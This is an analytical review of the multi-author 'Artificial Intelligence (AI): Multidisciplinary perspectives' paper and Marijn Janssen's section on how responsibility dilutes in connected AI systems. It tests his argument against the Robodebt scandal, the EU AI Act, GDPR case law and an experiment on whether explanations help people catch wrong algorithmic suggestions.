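# Marijn Janssen and the 2021 paper "Artificial Intelligence (AI): Multidisciplinary perspectives"

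## How the paper was made and what it claims about AI

*Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Dwivedi, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) surveys how AI may affect business, government, science and working life, and proposes a research agenda. It is a long opinion paper with 35 authors. It went online in August 2019 and appeared in volume 57 of the *International Journal of Information Management* in April 2021, so citations may give either year. Researchers have cited it several thousand times.

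Marijn Janssen, one of the 35, is a full professor in ICT and governance at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands and heads its department of Engineering Systems and Services. He studies the governance of digital government, open data and new technologies such as AI and blockchain, according to the AMS Institute's profile *Marijn Janssen*.

### From workshop to journal

The paper began with a workshop at Swansea University's School of Management on 13 June 2019. Lee Waters, a Welsh deputy minister, gave the keynote, and the panellists came from companies such as Fujitsu, Cisco and Airbus and from the funding agency Innovate UK. Crick, one of the Swansea authors, dates the workshop to August in a note of 29 August 2019, *New paper in IJIM on impact of AI*. That must be a slip, since the journal already had the manuscript by 11 July.

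The authors submitted the paper, which runs to about forty pages before the references, four weeks after the workshop. They sent a revised version on 2 August, and the journal accepted it the next day, 23 days after submission. That schedule left little time for checking. The journal labels it an "opinion paper", which fits because most of the sections are essays by people who know their field, with hardly any new data.

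Dwivedi and colleagues asked each invited expert for three to four pages and published the replies largely unedited, a format taken from a 2015 article on why information systems fail or succeed. They concede that this format makes the paper's overall logic uneven. Seventeen sections name their authors, 21 people in all. The introduction, literature review, discussion and conclusion are unsigned, and 14 of the paper's authors are not named on any section.

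The title page doesn't show who contributed what, because the authors from the fourth name on are listed alphabetically and declare equal contributions. Workshop attendance doesn't show it either, since some contributors sent in their text without attending and the acknowledgements don't identify them. Only the section Janssen signed, the last of the 17, can safely be attributed to him. In it he argues that responsibility becomes unclear once many parties share a system. He endorsed the joint sections only as one of 35 authors. He and Rony Medaglia, of Copenhagen Business School, are the only two authors with an address outside Britain and India. Part of the introduction covers the race between the United States and China, but no author has an address in either country.

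### A review built on titles

Dwivedi and colleagues use "artificial intelligence" broadly, for machines that take over tasks people now do, such as recognising speech or solving problems. Much of what they discuss is machine learning, in which a computer learns its decision rule from past examples rather than from a programmer. A conventional program might refuse a loan to anyone below a certain income, while a machine-learning program works out from thousands of earlier loans which combinations of facts tended to precede a default. Medaglia thinks this makes AI especially attractive to government, because circumstances keep changing and nobody can write a rule in advance for every case.

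For the literature review, the authors searched only the titles of publications in Scopus, an academic database. A title had to contain "artificial intelligence" and at least one of nine terms, including "benefit", "challenge", "barriers" and "agenda". This search misses work whose title uses "machine learning", "algorithms" or "big data" instead of "artificial intelligence", or names a particular harm instead of using a general word like "challenge".

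The signed sections cite several works that the joint review's search missed. Medaglia supports his warning about biased algorithms with "Big data's disparate impact", by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology at Edinburgh, cites "Gender shades", Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of unequal accuracy in commercial software that classifies faces by gender. John Edwards of Aston Business School draws on a survey of explainable artificial intelligence by Adadi and Berrada. None of these titles matches the search query. Adadi and Berrada's has the right subject but contains none of the nine terms. The joint review therefore leaves out some of the work on bias and explanation that matters most for governance, which appears only where an individual contributor happened to know it.

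The paper also does not report how many works the search returned or how the authors chose among them, so nobody can repeat the review. It cites works the query could not have found, including the McKinsey report from which it takes its best-known forecast.

### What the authors claim together

From the literature, Dwivedi and colleagues draw seven kinds of challenge. The examples below all come from their own list.

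| Kind of challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| Social | People hold unrealistic expectations of AI |
| Economic | Organisations may be unable to afford the computing |
| Data | Common standards for collecting data are missing |
| Organisational and managerial | Organisations resist sharing their data |
| Technological | Attackers make changes to an image or sound file that people do not notice but that cause a program to err |
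| Political, legal and policy | Rules of accountability for the use of AI are missing |
| Ethical | A machine's value judgements may not be compatible with human ones |

This overview of the challenges is useful, but it reflects its sources. It lists "country specific disease profiles" among the social challenges and high treatment costs for patients among the economic ones. The paper relies heavily on one study, by Sun and Medaglia (2019), of how policymakers, hospital staff and IT managers in China saw the adoption of AI in the public sector, and cites it under all seven headings. The challenges facing a Chinese hospital may well also apply to a tax office in Cardiff, but the review offers no evidence that they do.

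The technological challenge the paper discusses most is opacity, the difficulty of tracing an algorithm's output back to its inputs and reasons. Its counterpart is explainability, which Edwards defines as the ability to explain the reasoning behind a particular decision, classification or forecast. The early expert systems of the 1980s followed written rules, so a user could ask which rule the system had applied. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, and a list of weights doesn't tell a loan applicant why the bank refused them. Deep learning, which stacks several layers of such weights, makes the problem worse. Edwards adds that developers want to know how the system reached its output, while users want to know why.

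Edwards reports an argument by London (2019) that accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine. Doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work, and clinical trials can test a black box just as they test a drug. Edwards also doubts that human explanations are a good standard for judging machines, since interviewers who can explain why they hired someone may have been influenced by how the candidate walked across the room. In the joint discussion, the authors accept that there is probably a trade-off between transparency and performance. The signed sections don't support so firm a conclusion, since Edwards asks whether the trade-off has to exist at all and Medaglia thinks good design can reduce it.

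In the joint sections, Dwivedi and colleagues call governance "a key prerequisite" for the wide adoption of AI and refer to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily steer a new technology but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology and made it hard to steer.

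The authors do not resolve the dilemma, but their research agenda partly answers it by advising governments to replace long-term AI strategies with short and medium-term plans that they can revise. Two contributors take a similar view. Galanos wants plans of three to five years at most, and Santosh Misra, a senior official in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, quotes Klaus Schwab's call for "agile governance". Short plans limit the damage from an early mistake. They help less with the other half of the problem, because the technology can still become established faster than the rules change, even if a government revises them every few years.

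The authors conclude that AI will help people at work more than it will replace them. They use "human in the loop" to mean that a person checks, confirms or can overrule what an AI system proposes. In the version they take from Stead (2018), the machine calculates or predicts, and people explain the result and decide what to do. They expect workers to move up to design and analysis, though they ask whether this will hold in poorer countries. They also grant that low-skilled jobs will probably disappear.

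Crispin Coombs, of Loughborough University, also expects people to keep working alongside machines, but he raises the most serious problem with this picture. Research on pilots and air traffic controllers shows that people who supervise a reliable automatic system stop checking it properly and tend to follow its advice even when it is wrong. The better the system works, the less practice its supervisor gets and the worse that person copes when it fails, which is when the organisation most needs a human safeguard. Coombs calls for training and for systems that show their state continuously, instead of sounding an alarm only after something has gone wrong.

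### Where the contributors part ways

The paper's contributors disagree about how AI will affect jobs. Kenneth and Leslie Caroline Le Meunier-FitzHugh, who write on sales, head one of their paragraphs "AI is a job killer" and cite a forecast that 375 million jobs will be lost worldwide by 2030. The forecast deserves little weight because their source for it is a general science website. Spyros Samothrakis, of the University of Essex, writes that forty years of astounding technical progress have not reduced the need for labour.

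The sharpest disagreement is about the courts. Sujeet Sharma and Jang Bahadur Singh, of the Indian Institute of Management Tiruchirappalli, suggest that AI could help decide bail hearings in developing countries, where cases can wait for decades. They think machine learning is now robust enough to do this, and that it might decide faster and more accurately. Medaglia's warnings to government apply directly to this proposal, although he does not discuss bail. An algorithm that learns from past decisions can absorb their prejudices and favour the groups best represented in its data. If the algorithm is also opaque, the official can no longer account for the outcome, and the citizen is refused without an explanation.

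Medaglia's argument is stronger. Sharma and Singh cite only one source and give no error rate and no trial in a working court. They also don't mention that court records can't show whether the defendants whom judges kept in jail would have absconded. Their own section weakens their claim, because on the same page they warn that public bodies, which include courts, rarely have standards for storing data, and that training AI on poor data "will lead to disaster". These problems don't rule out AI in the courtroom for good, and Medaglia himself expects that well-governed systems could make officials less arbitrary, but "now robust" was an overstatement in 2019. In the joint discussion, Dwivedi and colleagues summarise Medaglia's concerns and, in the next sentence, repeat the claim about bail without comment.

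The paper's joint research agenda states that there is little evidence of governments having "any tangible strategy" or enough understanding to begin thinking about regulation. Misra's survey of several countries' priorities contradicts this. Germany had named transparency, privacy and ethics; Japan's economy ministry had listed employment, skills and changes to the law, among other things; and India had a National Strategy for AI, which put fairness, transparency, privacy and security first. The agenda's claim is broad, but a narrower reading of "strategy" would reconcile the two passages, because a list of priorities does not specify what a company must do. Misra himself found the lists too varied to be of practical use and proposed a scorecard to replace them.

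Galanos distrusts AI forecasting. He thinks famous outsiders such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk drew policymakers' attention to distant dangers and away from present ones, such as unequal access to data. His co-authors still included several forecasts in the joint sections, and some evidence now exists on three of them.

### The forecasts in 2026

Dwivedi and colleagues repeat a McKinsey Global Institute (2018) estimate that 70% of businesses would probably have adopted some form of AI by 2030. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which also issued the study. The version that the Federal Reserve Bank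 of Atlanta published on 24 March 2026 puts the share of firms using AI at around 70%. On this measure, these four rich countries reached McKinsey's figure about four years before 2030.

However, the adoption rate depends heavily on how firms are counted. An undated article by TechInformed, a trade news site, describes a US Federal Reserve comparison in which 18% of American firms use AI if every firm counts once, and 78% if firms are weighted by number of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9% of American firms but employ 56.2% of the workers, and they have adopted AI sooner. The forecast is about businesses, and the share of American businesses using AI is still far below 70% when each business counts once.

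The world as a whole is probably even further from the forecast. Vigneswara Ilavarasan, who contributed the section on India, cites an official count of 57.6 million Indian enterprises in 2011 and reports that two thirds of enterprises there used no electricity. So the forecast has come true early for large employers in rich countries, but it is still open for businesses in general. Firms that have adopted AI evidently did not wait for governments to settle how to regulate it, so the paper's description of governance as a prerequisite is wrong as a prediction, though it makes sense as advice.

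The same survey also provides evidence on whether AI assists or replaces workers. Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected productivity to rise by 1.4% on average and employment to fall by 0.7%, while employees expected employment to rise by 0.5%. These results fit the paper's view that AI would mostly assist workers, at least up to the start of 2026. They also fit the explanation that most firms had barely begun to use AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week.

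Dwivedi and colleagues were confident that artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks, would not arrive in the near future, and at one point they wondered whether it was possible at all. Samothrakis's reasons were that the systems of 2019 needed enormous amounts of data, failed outside the conditions of their training and tended to lose old knowledge when they learned something new.

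The claim cannot be strictly refuted because "near future" has no date, but later developments have weakened the reasoning behind it. The authors divided AI into programs for one domain and a distant general kind, with little in between. Language models now occupy much of that middle ground. By late 2026 a single model can write software, prove new theorems and answer questions about medicine or law. Misra mentions an early language model, GPT-2, which OpenAI had released only in a reduced version, but he treats it as a problem of accountability and misuse. The joint sections do not connect it with general intelligence.

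Whether present models count as general AI depends on the standard. The paper's joint text describes general AI loosely, as AI "able to perform numerous intelligent tasks", and present models already fit that description. It is harder to say whether they match people at every kind of intellectual work. The employment figures cannot settle that question because they reflect how much firms had used AI by January 2026, not what the models could do.

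## Why responsibility becomes unclear in connected AI systems

In his section of the paper, "Governance of AI and connected systems", Janssen asks who is responsible for a decision when several organisations have each supplied part of the system behind it. He thinks nobody can then say clearly who had to keep the system working properly and prevent its mistakes, a problem he calls the "dilution of responsibilities". The section is less than two pages long, and its argument doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes.

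### The argument step by step

A connected system is a network of sensors, data, algorithms, software, people and organisations that together produce a decision. Janssen's examples include self-driving cars, smart homes and energy networks. He never sets his argument out formally, but it comes to this:

1. AI now runs inside networks whose parts belong to different parties. Some of the computing happens at or near the sensor ("edge computing"), which speeds up the reaction and keeps private data from travelling. The rest happens in company data centres or in a cloud that someone else owns.
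2. Many organisations collect the data and change it as they process it, and others may then use it for a purpose the collectors never had in mind.
3. Because the components sit on top of one another and connect at several levels, people struggle to trace a failure back to its cause.
4. To hold a party responsible, someone must either trace the failure to that party or point to a duty it neglected. In these networks the parties share roles and operate the system jointly, so their duties are unclear too.
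5. Responsibility therefore becomes diluted.

The first sentence of step 4 is not in Janssen's text, but his conclusion doesn't follow without it.

Step 2 is about data provenance, the record of where data came from, why someone collected it and how it changed along the way. Janssen says this record often lacks the data's purpose, limits on use, owner, owner's consent and quality. Suppose a city counts cars to time its traffic lights, but not on Sundays. The gap doesn't matter for timing the lights, but if an insurer later buys the counts to set its prices, the gap could distort those prices, and the insurer may have no way of knowing about it.

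Janssen also sees a paradox in AI becoming more widespread but less visible. For example, the owner of a washing machine that starts when electricity is cheap doesn't notice the algorithm inside it. This is less of a paradox than he suggests, since people stop noticing most technologies once they are part of ordinary appliances. But this lack of visibility does make responsibility harder to establish, because people who don't know that an algorithm made a decision about them have little reason to challenge it.

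Janssen's main example is an algorithm that gives a wrong result because of anomalies in data from several sensors. The data provider answers that data quality is never 100%, and may have stated this in its contract. The algorithm provider blames the data. Janssen asks who is responsible and leaves the question open.

The algorithm provider has a weaker excuse than the data provider. If the contract does not guarantee perfect data, the algorithm provider should expect errors, and a competent one would test for odd readings before acting on them. The example also leaves out the organisation that combined the data with the algorithm. That organisation chose both suppliers and was probably the only party able to see the whole system. It bears much of the fault if it never settled who would check the readings.

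Responsibility can be unclear even when every supplier does what it promised. Janssen gives no figures, so this example is not his. A decision passes through ten components, each of which is right 99% of the time. Their errors are independent, and any one error makes the decision wrong. The chance of a correct decision is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so roughly one decision in ten is wrong even though every supplier has met its target. With fifty components, the chance of a correct decision falls to about 60%.

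However, the same arithmetic counts against step 3. In about 96% of the failures, exactly one of the ten components has erred, so an investigator with good logs could usually identify it. But that component's supplier has still kept to its contract, and nobody promised 99% for the chain as a whole. When errors occur together, as they often do in practice, the chain fails less often than the calculation suggests, but each failure involves more suppliers.

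### Many hands, opaque machines and missing duties

Janssen treats three problems as one. They have different causes, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the others.

Political theorists call the difficulty of assigning responsibility among many contributors the "problem of many hands". In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Dennis Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He rejected the usual solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone collectively, and proposed judging each person by what they caused and how freely they acted. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) added that whether an investigator can identify who is responsible depends largely on how the investigator describes the outcome. An investigator who can't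 name the person who caused an oil spill may still be able to name the one who skipped a safety precaution. Even so, he thinks the harm can exceed the sum of everyone's individual faults, as it does in the chain of ten components.

Janssen's example of opacity is a deep learning application where nobody knows how it reaches a decision. (The printed text has "now known", evidently a slip for "not known".) Even if a single firm built, owned and ran such a system, it could still be unable to explain what the system did.

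In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. An operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying how the machine will behave. If the machine keeps to the specification, the operator is responsible for the consequences, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning in use breaks this arrangement because it changes its own rules after leaving the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this behaviour, so Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be blamed.

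In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of the dangers. This closes much of the gap in responsibility, because a manufacturer who can't predict a particular error can often predict the kind of error, and can warn customers, set limits or decide not to sell.

The remaining problem, a missing duty, can arise even with few people and simple technology. Two departments might share a simple spreadsheet, each assuming that the other checks it. Better records of who did what would help with many hands, and testing or explanation would help with opacity, but when a duty is missing, someone has to assign it. Janssen cites neither Thompson nor Matthias in his section, and his phrase "dilution of responsibilities" covers all three problems.

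### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which Janssen does not discuss, is a real failure on which to test the argument. The scheme automated a fixed rule that officials had chosen, without using machine learning. Anton van den Hengel makes this point in the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (2023), writing that automation magnifies the impact of human decisions, "but they remain human decisions". The case can therefore test whether responsibility gets lost when several organisations share data and software, but not what Janssen writes about deep learning.

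A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can demand documents and question witnesses, reported on the scheme in 2023. Its overview appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services compared the income that people on benefits had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the recipient didn't explain why, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights of the reported period, which was often a whole year. But by law, the benefit depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand. Under Robodebt, the department set out to process 866,857 from three past years.

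A student might earn A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claim benefit in the other 13, when she earns nothing. Under simplified rules, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, so she is entitled to the full A$600 in every fortnight she claims. Averaging her A$13,000 over the year gives A$500 a fortnight, which is A$350 over the limit and cuts her apparent entitlement by A$175. Over 13 fortnights she appears to owe A$2,275, or A$2,502.50 with a 10% penalty, when she actually owes nothing.

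By 27 January 2017 the online system had used averaging to produce debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled a further A$1.751 billion of debt.

The Royal Commission found fault at nearly every stage. In late 2014, lawyers at a second department, Social Services, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, that the scheme would need new legislation, and he agreed that they should develop the scheme and work on the legal change. Within two weeks, a draft proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet approved the scheme without a change in the law.

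The bodies that should have caught the error didn't stop it either. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials first withheld the 2014 advice, then explained it away with an account that the Royal Commission found to be untrue. The Ombudsman decided not to question the scheme's legality, and ministers then cited his report as proof that it was lawful. Members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly set aside debts because averaging could not prove them, but Human Services corrected only those cases and carried on with the rest. The government did not give up debts based solely on averaging until November 2019, after two recipients had taken it to the Federal Court.

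Much of this fits Janssen's diagnosis. The government used annual figures collected for tax to decide fortnightly entitlements, which is the kind of data reuse he warns about. Knowledge was also scattered, because lawyers in the two departments failed to share their advice, as Lawyers Weekly reported. Recipients couldn't tell how the software had calculated their debts because the notices didn't explain it. But the cause of the error was not hard to trace inside government. Officials themselves had chosen averaging, and government lawyers had seen the legal problem before the scheme began. Step 3 of the argument, that the system's complexity is to blame, therefore fails here, even though responsibility still became unclear.

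The departments had also assigned duties. Their agreement required Human Services to refer tribunal decisions that raised important points of law, and it should have referred these. Robodebt is mainly a case of many hands, made worse by officials who ignored their duties or lied. Janssen's account does little to explain the lying, because he describes dilution as an effect of complexity on well-meaning organisations. People can also use a shared system to hide their own responsibility.

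Finding out who did what took a Royal Commission that heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and received more than 958,000 documents. In a sealed chapter, it referred Morrison and five senior officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. That body's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of the officials. Mark Withnell had in 2015 misled Social Services about averaging, and Serena Wilson had in 2017 misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because a criminal court could not use key admissions they had made to its investigators.

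The two inquiries reached different conclusions about Morrison, the most senior person involved. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), the Royal Commission referred him for knowingly allowing others to mislead Cabinet. The anti-corruption investigation concluded that he was entitled to rely on his officials. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, quotes its finding that his failure to notice the problem was "caused by the failure of DHS and DSS", the two departments. Corruption is a narrower charge than bad judgement, but this explains only some of the difference, because the investigators also rejected the idea that he should have realised the proposal was misleading. The Monash Lens commentary *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* objects that ministers can now escape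 blame by saying that nobody advised them. This disagreement supports Janssen's conclusion better than anything else in the case, because it remained after two inquiries with wide powers.

### Paying without finding fault

All this tracing may seem unnecessary, because a legislature can make the operator or the manufacturer pay for any harm a system does, without asking which component failed or who was careless. In Janssen's sensor example, it could make the company running the system compensate the injured person and leave that company to argue with its suppliers afterwards. A disclaimer between two firms would then not prevent the victim from being compensated. Step 4 is false if being responsible means having to pay.

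Two cases support this. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the American government held BP responsible for the clean-up and for compensating victims. Thompson notes that four years later, investigators and courts had still not entirely settled which companies and people were responsible for the spill. In Australia, the government's chief legal adviser warned in May 2020 that the government was bound to lose the recipients' claim for unjust enrichment, which depended on whether it had kept money it had no right to. The government then announced the refunds, three years before the Royal Commission reported on who had done what.

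But a payment doesn't show who was at fault. Thompson accepts that organisations should face legal and financial sanctions, and objects only to stopping there. If the organisation alone is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, however differently they behaved. Reformers also need to know which role failed. Thompson criticises the American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for writing that "information was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it, so nobody could tell which job to redesign.

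The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) could make specific recommendations because it had traced the decisions. Australia could not have learned what to repair from the refunds. The commission recommended that proposals to Cabinet include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, that the two departments disclose legal advice to each other where their work overlaps, and that government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. A company that has to pay for every failure might look for such faults on its own to save money. That incentive is probably weaker in a government department, where taxpayers bear the cost.

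Thompson proposes that organisations name overseers in advance, so that everyone knows whom to blame if a known weakness goes uncorrected. He adds that overseers need independence and information. Australia already had an overseer in the Ombudsman, who got the 2014 legal advice only after pressing for it. Even then, he did not challenge the departments' explanation, and he reported, with "a good deal of input" from Human Services staff, that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law.

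## Janssen's remedies and how well they hold up

Janssen's section ends with a research agenda of five items. Most of them describe what a good system would be like, and only the last is about who has to make it so. To take an example that is not Janssen's, suppose an insurer buys a city's traffic counts without knowing that nobody counted on Sundays. Most of the items would describe a system in which the insurer knew about the gap, while the last would be about who has to make sure the insurer knows.

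| Remedy | What Janssen asks for | What it could mean for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Systems perspective | Study how the parts of the whole network affect one another | Follow the counts from the roadside to the price |
| Robust decisions from uneven data | Design systems that decide reliably when data vary in quality or come from another purpose | Keep the missing Sundays from distorting prices |
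| Value-aware systems | Represent society's norms and values in the system | Settle whether people on busy roads may fairly pay more |
| Compliance-by-design | Build laws and values in from the start, so that the system itself upholds them | Make the software reject data that the city may not sell |
| AI governance | Define responsibilities and assess risks, for single systems and for the network | Name the person who checks bought data |

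Value-aware systems and compliance-by-design overlap, since Janssen mentions values under both. Value-awareness concerns what a system should respect, and compliance-by-design is a method for making sure that it does. Governance is the most important of the five remedies and the only one that can create a missing duty. Janssen wants it to cover biased or missing data, theft and criminals who take over a system, and to apply to the whole network as well as each system in it. But a network that belongs to many organisations has no management, and he doesn't say who should govern it. A regulator could do so, or a large customer could impose terms through its contracts, but the remedy can't be put into practice until someone is chosen.

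### Building the law into the software

Janssen illustrates compliance-by-design with facial recognition. Operators should warn people when such a system tracks them, and people should have the right to refuse. A sign at the entrance is enough for the warning, but a refusal is much harder to honour. A camera in a railway station films everyone, and the software can leave out the people who refused only if it recognises them. The operator would therefore have to store the faces of the people who refused and compare every passer-by with them.

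An airport can avoid this by offering a staffed lane beside the automatic gate. Police looking for a suspect can't offer an alternative, because the suspect would refuse the search by camera. A legislature has to decide whether the right to refuse should be overridden in that case, and designers can't settle the question by starting early. In a connected system, every organisation that received a copy of the image would also have to honour the refusal.

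Compliance-by-design works best for exact rules that software can check by itself, such as deleting footage after 24 hours. But Janssen, Hartog and colleagues acknowledge in *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (2020) that legislation is usually abstract, that someone must interpret it before it can become a rule in a program, and that the program may not capture all the exceptions. The interpretation can also be wrong, as it was in Robodebt, where the software correctly applied an unlawful rule.

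The European Union's AI Act, its main law on AI, shows how long it can take to turn law into technical requirements. Under the Act, high-risk systems are presumed to comply if they follow harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that developers can build to. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European Commission requested these standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had been published. Lawmakers gave the delay as one reason for amending the Act, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Janssen's advice to consider the law from the start is sound, but a developer who follows it may find no exact requirements to build in.

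### Scoring the components

Santosh Misra, whose section comes just before Janssen's, has a more practical proposal. His framework, TAM-DEF, sets out six matters that a government should examine before it uses an AI system:

- ethics
- transparency and audit
- accountability and legal issues
- fairness and equity
- protection against misuse
- the digital divide, including communities about which little data exists

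He uses these to derive the DEEP-MAX scorecard, which rates an AI component on privacy, ethics, diversity, equity, auditability, consistency across societies and protection against misuse. Testers would run each component on standard data sets and record its seven scores on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter unnoticed. They would repeat the tests periodically because many systems keep learning.

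A buyer could use such scores to compare two products, which Janssen's agenda does not make possible. But Misra leaves accountability out of the scorecard because, he says, laws differ between countries and the subject "does not lend itself easily towards scorecard mathematics". The omission is reasonable, since accountability depends on an arrangement between organisations and cannot be measured in a component. With accountability left out, though, a department could buy only highly rated components and still not know who must act when the system fails.

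Misra expects component scores to give a department an objective view of its whole system. Low scores would be a useful warning, but the whole system can fail even if every component scores well. Suppose one database holds diagnoses with dates of birth and postcodes but no names, while another holds names, dates of birth and postcodes but nothing sensitive. Each might pass a privacy test, but anyone who joins them can work out many people's illnesses. Similarly, a model that scored well for fairness on complete test data can become unfair if it receives readings only from wealthy districts. Testers therefore need to examine the assembled system in actual use, and again whenever someone replaces a part. On this point Janssen's systems perspective is better than Misra's scorecard, although Janssen offers no test of his own.

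The AI Act instead makes one party, the provider, answerable for a high-risk system as a whole. The amended Article 25, printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider and its suppliers of models, tools, services and components to agree in writing what information and technical access the provider needs. This would help in Janssen's example of the faulty sensor data, where each supplier blames the other. However, the article does not list data among the things supplied, and it exempts publicly available open-source components other than general-purpose models.

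### Values that conflict

Janssen accepts that norms differ between societies but thinks that designers can embed universal values. He lists none and gives no rule for resolving conflicts between them. His later work weakens that view. De Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen (2022), in *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI*, observe that norms can differ even within one society, which is why policy-making needs deliberation. One of their cases is SyRI, a Dutch system that combined personal data from many public agencies to look for fraud and marked whole neighbourhoods as suspicious. The public objected to the method, which could make anyone a suspect, against the presumption of innocence, rather than to the aim of catching fraud.

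Even a value that everyone accepts can have two incompatible meanings. Another of their cases is American software that predicts whether defendants will re-offend. In an invented example, 50 of 100 people in group A would re-offend, and 20 of 100 in group B. In both groups, 60% of those labelled "high risk" re-offend, and 10% of those labelled "low risk", so each label means the same for everyone. For this to hold, the software must label 80 people in group A as high risk and 20 in group B. It then wrongly labels as high risk 32 of the 50 people in group A who would not re-offend, or 64%, but only 8 of the 80 in group B, or 10%.

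One person can call this equal treatment because the labels are equally reliable, and another can call it discrimination because harmless people in group A fare much worse. As long as the groups re-offend at different rates and some high-risk labels are wrong, no designer can satisfy both. Telling designers to embed equality does not help them choose between these views.

Legislators sometimes write the missing rule themselves. To find out whether a system discriminates by ethnicity, a developer may need data on ethnicity, which privacy law protects. The amended AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data would do, but they must restrict access to it and delete it afterwards. Settling this one conflict between non-discrimination and privacy took several paragraphs of law.

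### The right to an explanation

Janssen cites the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, as an example of a value already in law. Under the GDPR, he writes, automated decisions should be explainable to the people they affect. John Edwards, in the same paper, writes that the right to an explanation is in Recital 71. A recital helps courts interpret an EU law but does not create a right by itself, so in 2019 Janssen's statement went further than the text clearly allowed.

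The Court of Justice of the European Union has since moved the law towards his reading. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit too low. The court held that Article 15, a binding part of the GDPR, gave her a right to learn which procedure and principles the credit firm had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but the firm might tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the firm claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs her right to the information against the firm's interest in secrecy.

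This right is narrower than Janssen's sentence suggests, because it covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. But the court had already ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In connected systems, then, the firm that calculates a score can't always avoid responsibility by pointing to the firm that uses it.

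Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions people make with the help of AI. Anyone seriously harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and public benefits. European Parliament Research reports that the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027. The amendments left the dates of obligations they don't address unchanged, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026). Because Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, it has probably applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. It may have little practical effect until December 2027, because the duties to document and log these systems, which make a good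 explanation possible, do not apply before then.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Governments also hope that explanations will help their staff notice when an algorithm is wrong. In the 2020 experiment, Janssen and colleagues gave participants 30 applications for asylum or a Dutch residence permit, together with the relevant law, and asked them to grant or refuse each one. In one of three conditions, participants had no help. In another, they saw a suggestion from business rules (explicit rules written by people) and could inspect the rules and data behind it. In the third, they saw a suggestion from machine learning and a figure for its certainty, but no reasons. The researchers made half of the suggestions wrong.

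The participants were mostly master's students preparing for work in government, plus a few civil servants. "Experienced" meant that they had applied for a Dutch permit themselves. The average scores correspond to these error rates:

| Participants | No algorithm | Machine learning | Business rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 29% | 23% | 19% |
| Experienced | 16% | 13% | 9% |
| All | 23% | 18% | 14% |

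Janssen and colleagues conclude that explainable algorithms and experience both help, but that even experienced people miss mistakes. They warn that algorithms "might easily blind people", but participants rejected most of the wrong suggestions. Someone who followed every suggestion would have got half the cases wrong. With business rules, participants made 4.2 errors on average, so they must have rejected at least 72% of the 15 wrong suggestions. With machine learning, they rejected at least 64%.

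The improvement is puzzling, because a suggestion that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss when there are only two possible answers. Participants probably benefited from something else, such as the displayed rules, the certainty figure or a reason to check again.

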